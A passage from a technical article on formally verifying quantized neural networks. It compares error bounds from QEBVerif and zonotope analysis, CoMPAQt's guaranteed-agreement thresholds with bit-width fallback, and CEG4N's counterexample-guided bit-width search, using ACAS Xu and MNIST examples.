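Even the best average here is too wide for many purposes. In the QEBVerif experiments, the loosest error bound for ACAS Xu was 0.4, and proving it requires an interval no wider than 0.8. The comparison may also depend heavily on the networks and the input point. At 8 bits and radius 6, Debbas and colleagues report an average width of 7.6 for QEBVerif's symbolic analysis. Zhang and colleagues report 0.16 for the same setting, but only for the predicted class of one network on five input points.

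The zonotope method analyses f and g separately and subtracts the results, so it can lose the information that both networks receive the same input. At radius 19, its widths changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, which suggests that they hardly measure quantization error. Sharing the input variables between the two analyses barely changed the average width. The looseness at large radii therefore seems to come mainly from approximating each network's activations separately.

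### A guarantee for every input

*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) presents CoMPAQt, a tool that bounds the chosen class's lead rather than the individual scores. For each class c, it looks for the largest lead with which g can choose c while f chooses another class. If g chooses c with a larger lead than that, f must choose c too. By the margin rule, this threshold can't exceed 2e, and it may be much smaller.

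The threshold covers the whole input space, not one region around one image, so any robustness proof about g would carry over to f as long as g's lead stays above the threshold. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use it while the network runs. The device evaluates the 8-bit network first and accepts its answer if the lead is large enough. Otherwise it tries a 12-bit or 16-bit version, and if none of them gives a large enough lead, it runs the original. The final classification always matches the original's.

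CoMPAQt finds the threshold with a mixed-integer program that contains both networks. An exact description of an 8-bit neuron would need ten 0-or-1 variables, so CoMPAQt encloses the rounding steps in a parallelogram, which takes only one or two. It also limits how far each neuron in g can differ from its counterpart in f. Without these two measures, the threshold for a 16-bit network that predicts credit defaults was 5.54 instead of 0.23. If the solver runs out of time, it returns a threshold that is higher than necessary but still safe.

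The networks have to be small because the guarantee covers every input. The largest fully connected ones have two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and each class has a limit of 1.5 hours on 32 cores. For the MNIST network of that size, the results were:

| Bits | Average threshold | Test images with a guarantee | Test images classified the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.85 | 13.95% | 98.66% |
| 12 | 0.16 | 90.98% | 99.91% |
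| 16 | 0.012 | 99.42% | 99.99% |

At 8 bits, the original and quantized networks almost always agree, but CoMPAQt can guarantee agreement for only about one image in seven. The guarantee was less conservative on other data. Averaged over all the networks tested, it covered 54.7% of test inputs at 8 bits.

Starting with 8 bits and using more when necessary reduced the computation needed for multiplication by a factor of 4.27 on average, compared with always running the original. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen estimate this computation from the square of the number of bits, not from measurements on a device. However, a device that stores the 8-, 12-, 16- and 32-bit versions needs 68 bits per weight instead of 32, which more than doubles the storage.

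They also simulated an aircraft-avoidance system with five small networks trained on ACAS Xu data. In one encounter, the 8-bit networks steered the aircraft along a different but safe path, but the 4-bit networks brought the two aircraft within 500 feet of each other. With fallback, the aircraft followed exactly the same path as with the original networks in all 10,000 simulations.

### Whether bounding the difference is any easier

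In the worst case, deciding whether f and g stay within a given distance is at least as hard as verifying f. For a fixed quantization step, we can shrink any ReLU network's weights and biases, layer by layer, until every one is less than half a step. This only multiplies the output by a known factor. Quantization then rounds every weight and bias to zero, so the quantized network always outputs zero, and the difference between the two networks is the shrunk network's output. A tool that could always decide whether this difference stays below a limit could therefore decide whether the original network's output stays below a rescaled limit, which is an ordinary verification query.

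Nobody would deploy that quantized network, and a loose bound for realistic ones often takes little time to compute. QEBVerif's symbolic analysis took less than five minutes on the 8-bit version of the classifier with 4,096 ReLUs. It is harder to get a bound smaller than half of g's lead. When the symbolic analysis fails to do so, the exact program has to include both f and g, so it is larger than the program that would verify f directly.

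Verifying a single property of f through g therefore makes little sense unless g is much easier to verify, and the comparisons in the earlier sections give little reason to expect that at 6 or 8 bits. Binarized networks can be far easier to verify, but their scores are likely to be far from the original's because they use so few bits. The effort is easier to justify if the engineer can reuse one error bound for many properties, as with a threshold that covers the whole input space.

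### Choosing the bit width with counterexamples

An engineer can search for a quantization that keeps the classifications the same, rather than quantize first and then check how much changed. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) does this by alternating between two programs. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidates by mixing and mutating them, searches for a small total number of bits, with 2 to 52 bits for each layer. The software verifier ESBMC then looks for an input in the chosen regions that the quantized network classifies differently from the original. If it finds one, every later candidate must classify that input correctly. The process ends when ESBMC finds no such input, or fails if even 52 bits per layer isn't enough.

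The list saves work because running a candidate on a stored counterexample takes much less computation than calling the verifier. But a proof for one candidate doesn't apply to another, even a wider one, because robustness isn't monotonic in bit width. A network that passes with 5 bits in some layer could still fail with 6.

Matos and colleagues tested CEG4N on five ACAS Xu networks and on much smaller classifiers for digits, flowers and wheat seeds. It found suitable bit widths for these networks, and the quantized networks were up to 72% more accurate than those from an existing quantization method. CEG4N quantizes only weights and biases, so the result doesn't cover a device that also rounds the values between layers.

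The method's formal definition also assumes that f gives the same class throughout each region. ESBMC then has to prove a robustness property of the quantized network, and the agreement with f follows from the assumption. CEG4N therefore helps an engineer preserve a known result about f, but it doesn't establish a new one.

### Which network to verify

If the device runs the quantized network, that is the network to verify. Henzinger and colleagues argue that a verifier should ideally model the device's arithmetic, and mention Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, which was designed for 8-bit networks. In such a system, the original network f may be only a step in producing the quantized network g. Safety then doesn't depend on whether a proof about g also holds for f, and a proof about f may not hold for g.

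On the MNIST classifier, the quantized network was more often open to attack where the original was robust than the other way round. The 6-bit network was open to attack on 61 (27%) of the 223 images on which the original was robust. The original was open to attack on 8 (5%) of the 170 images on which the 6-bit network was robust. At 8 bits, the figures were 7 of 223 and 1 of 217. This asymmetry may be particular to that classifier. It also partly reflects the 6-bit network's lower accuracy, since the images on which it is still robust are probably the easy ones.

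Verifying the real-valued network can still be a practical way to get a result about the deployed one, because real-valued verifiers handle larger networks than exact integer methods have so far. The engineer then has to prove that the lead on f is larger than 2e and that the exact integer network the device runs differs from f by at most e. If several quantized versions of f are in use, one proof of the lead covers every version whose error bound is small enough, and the others each need their own proof.
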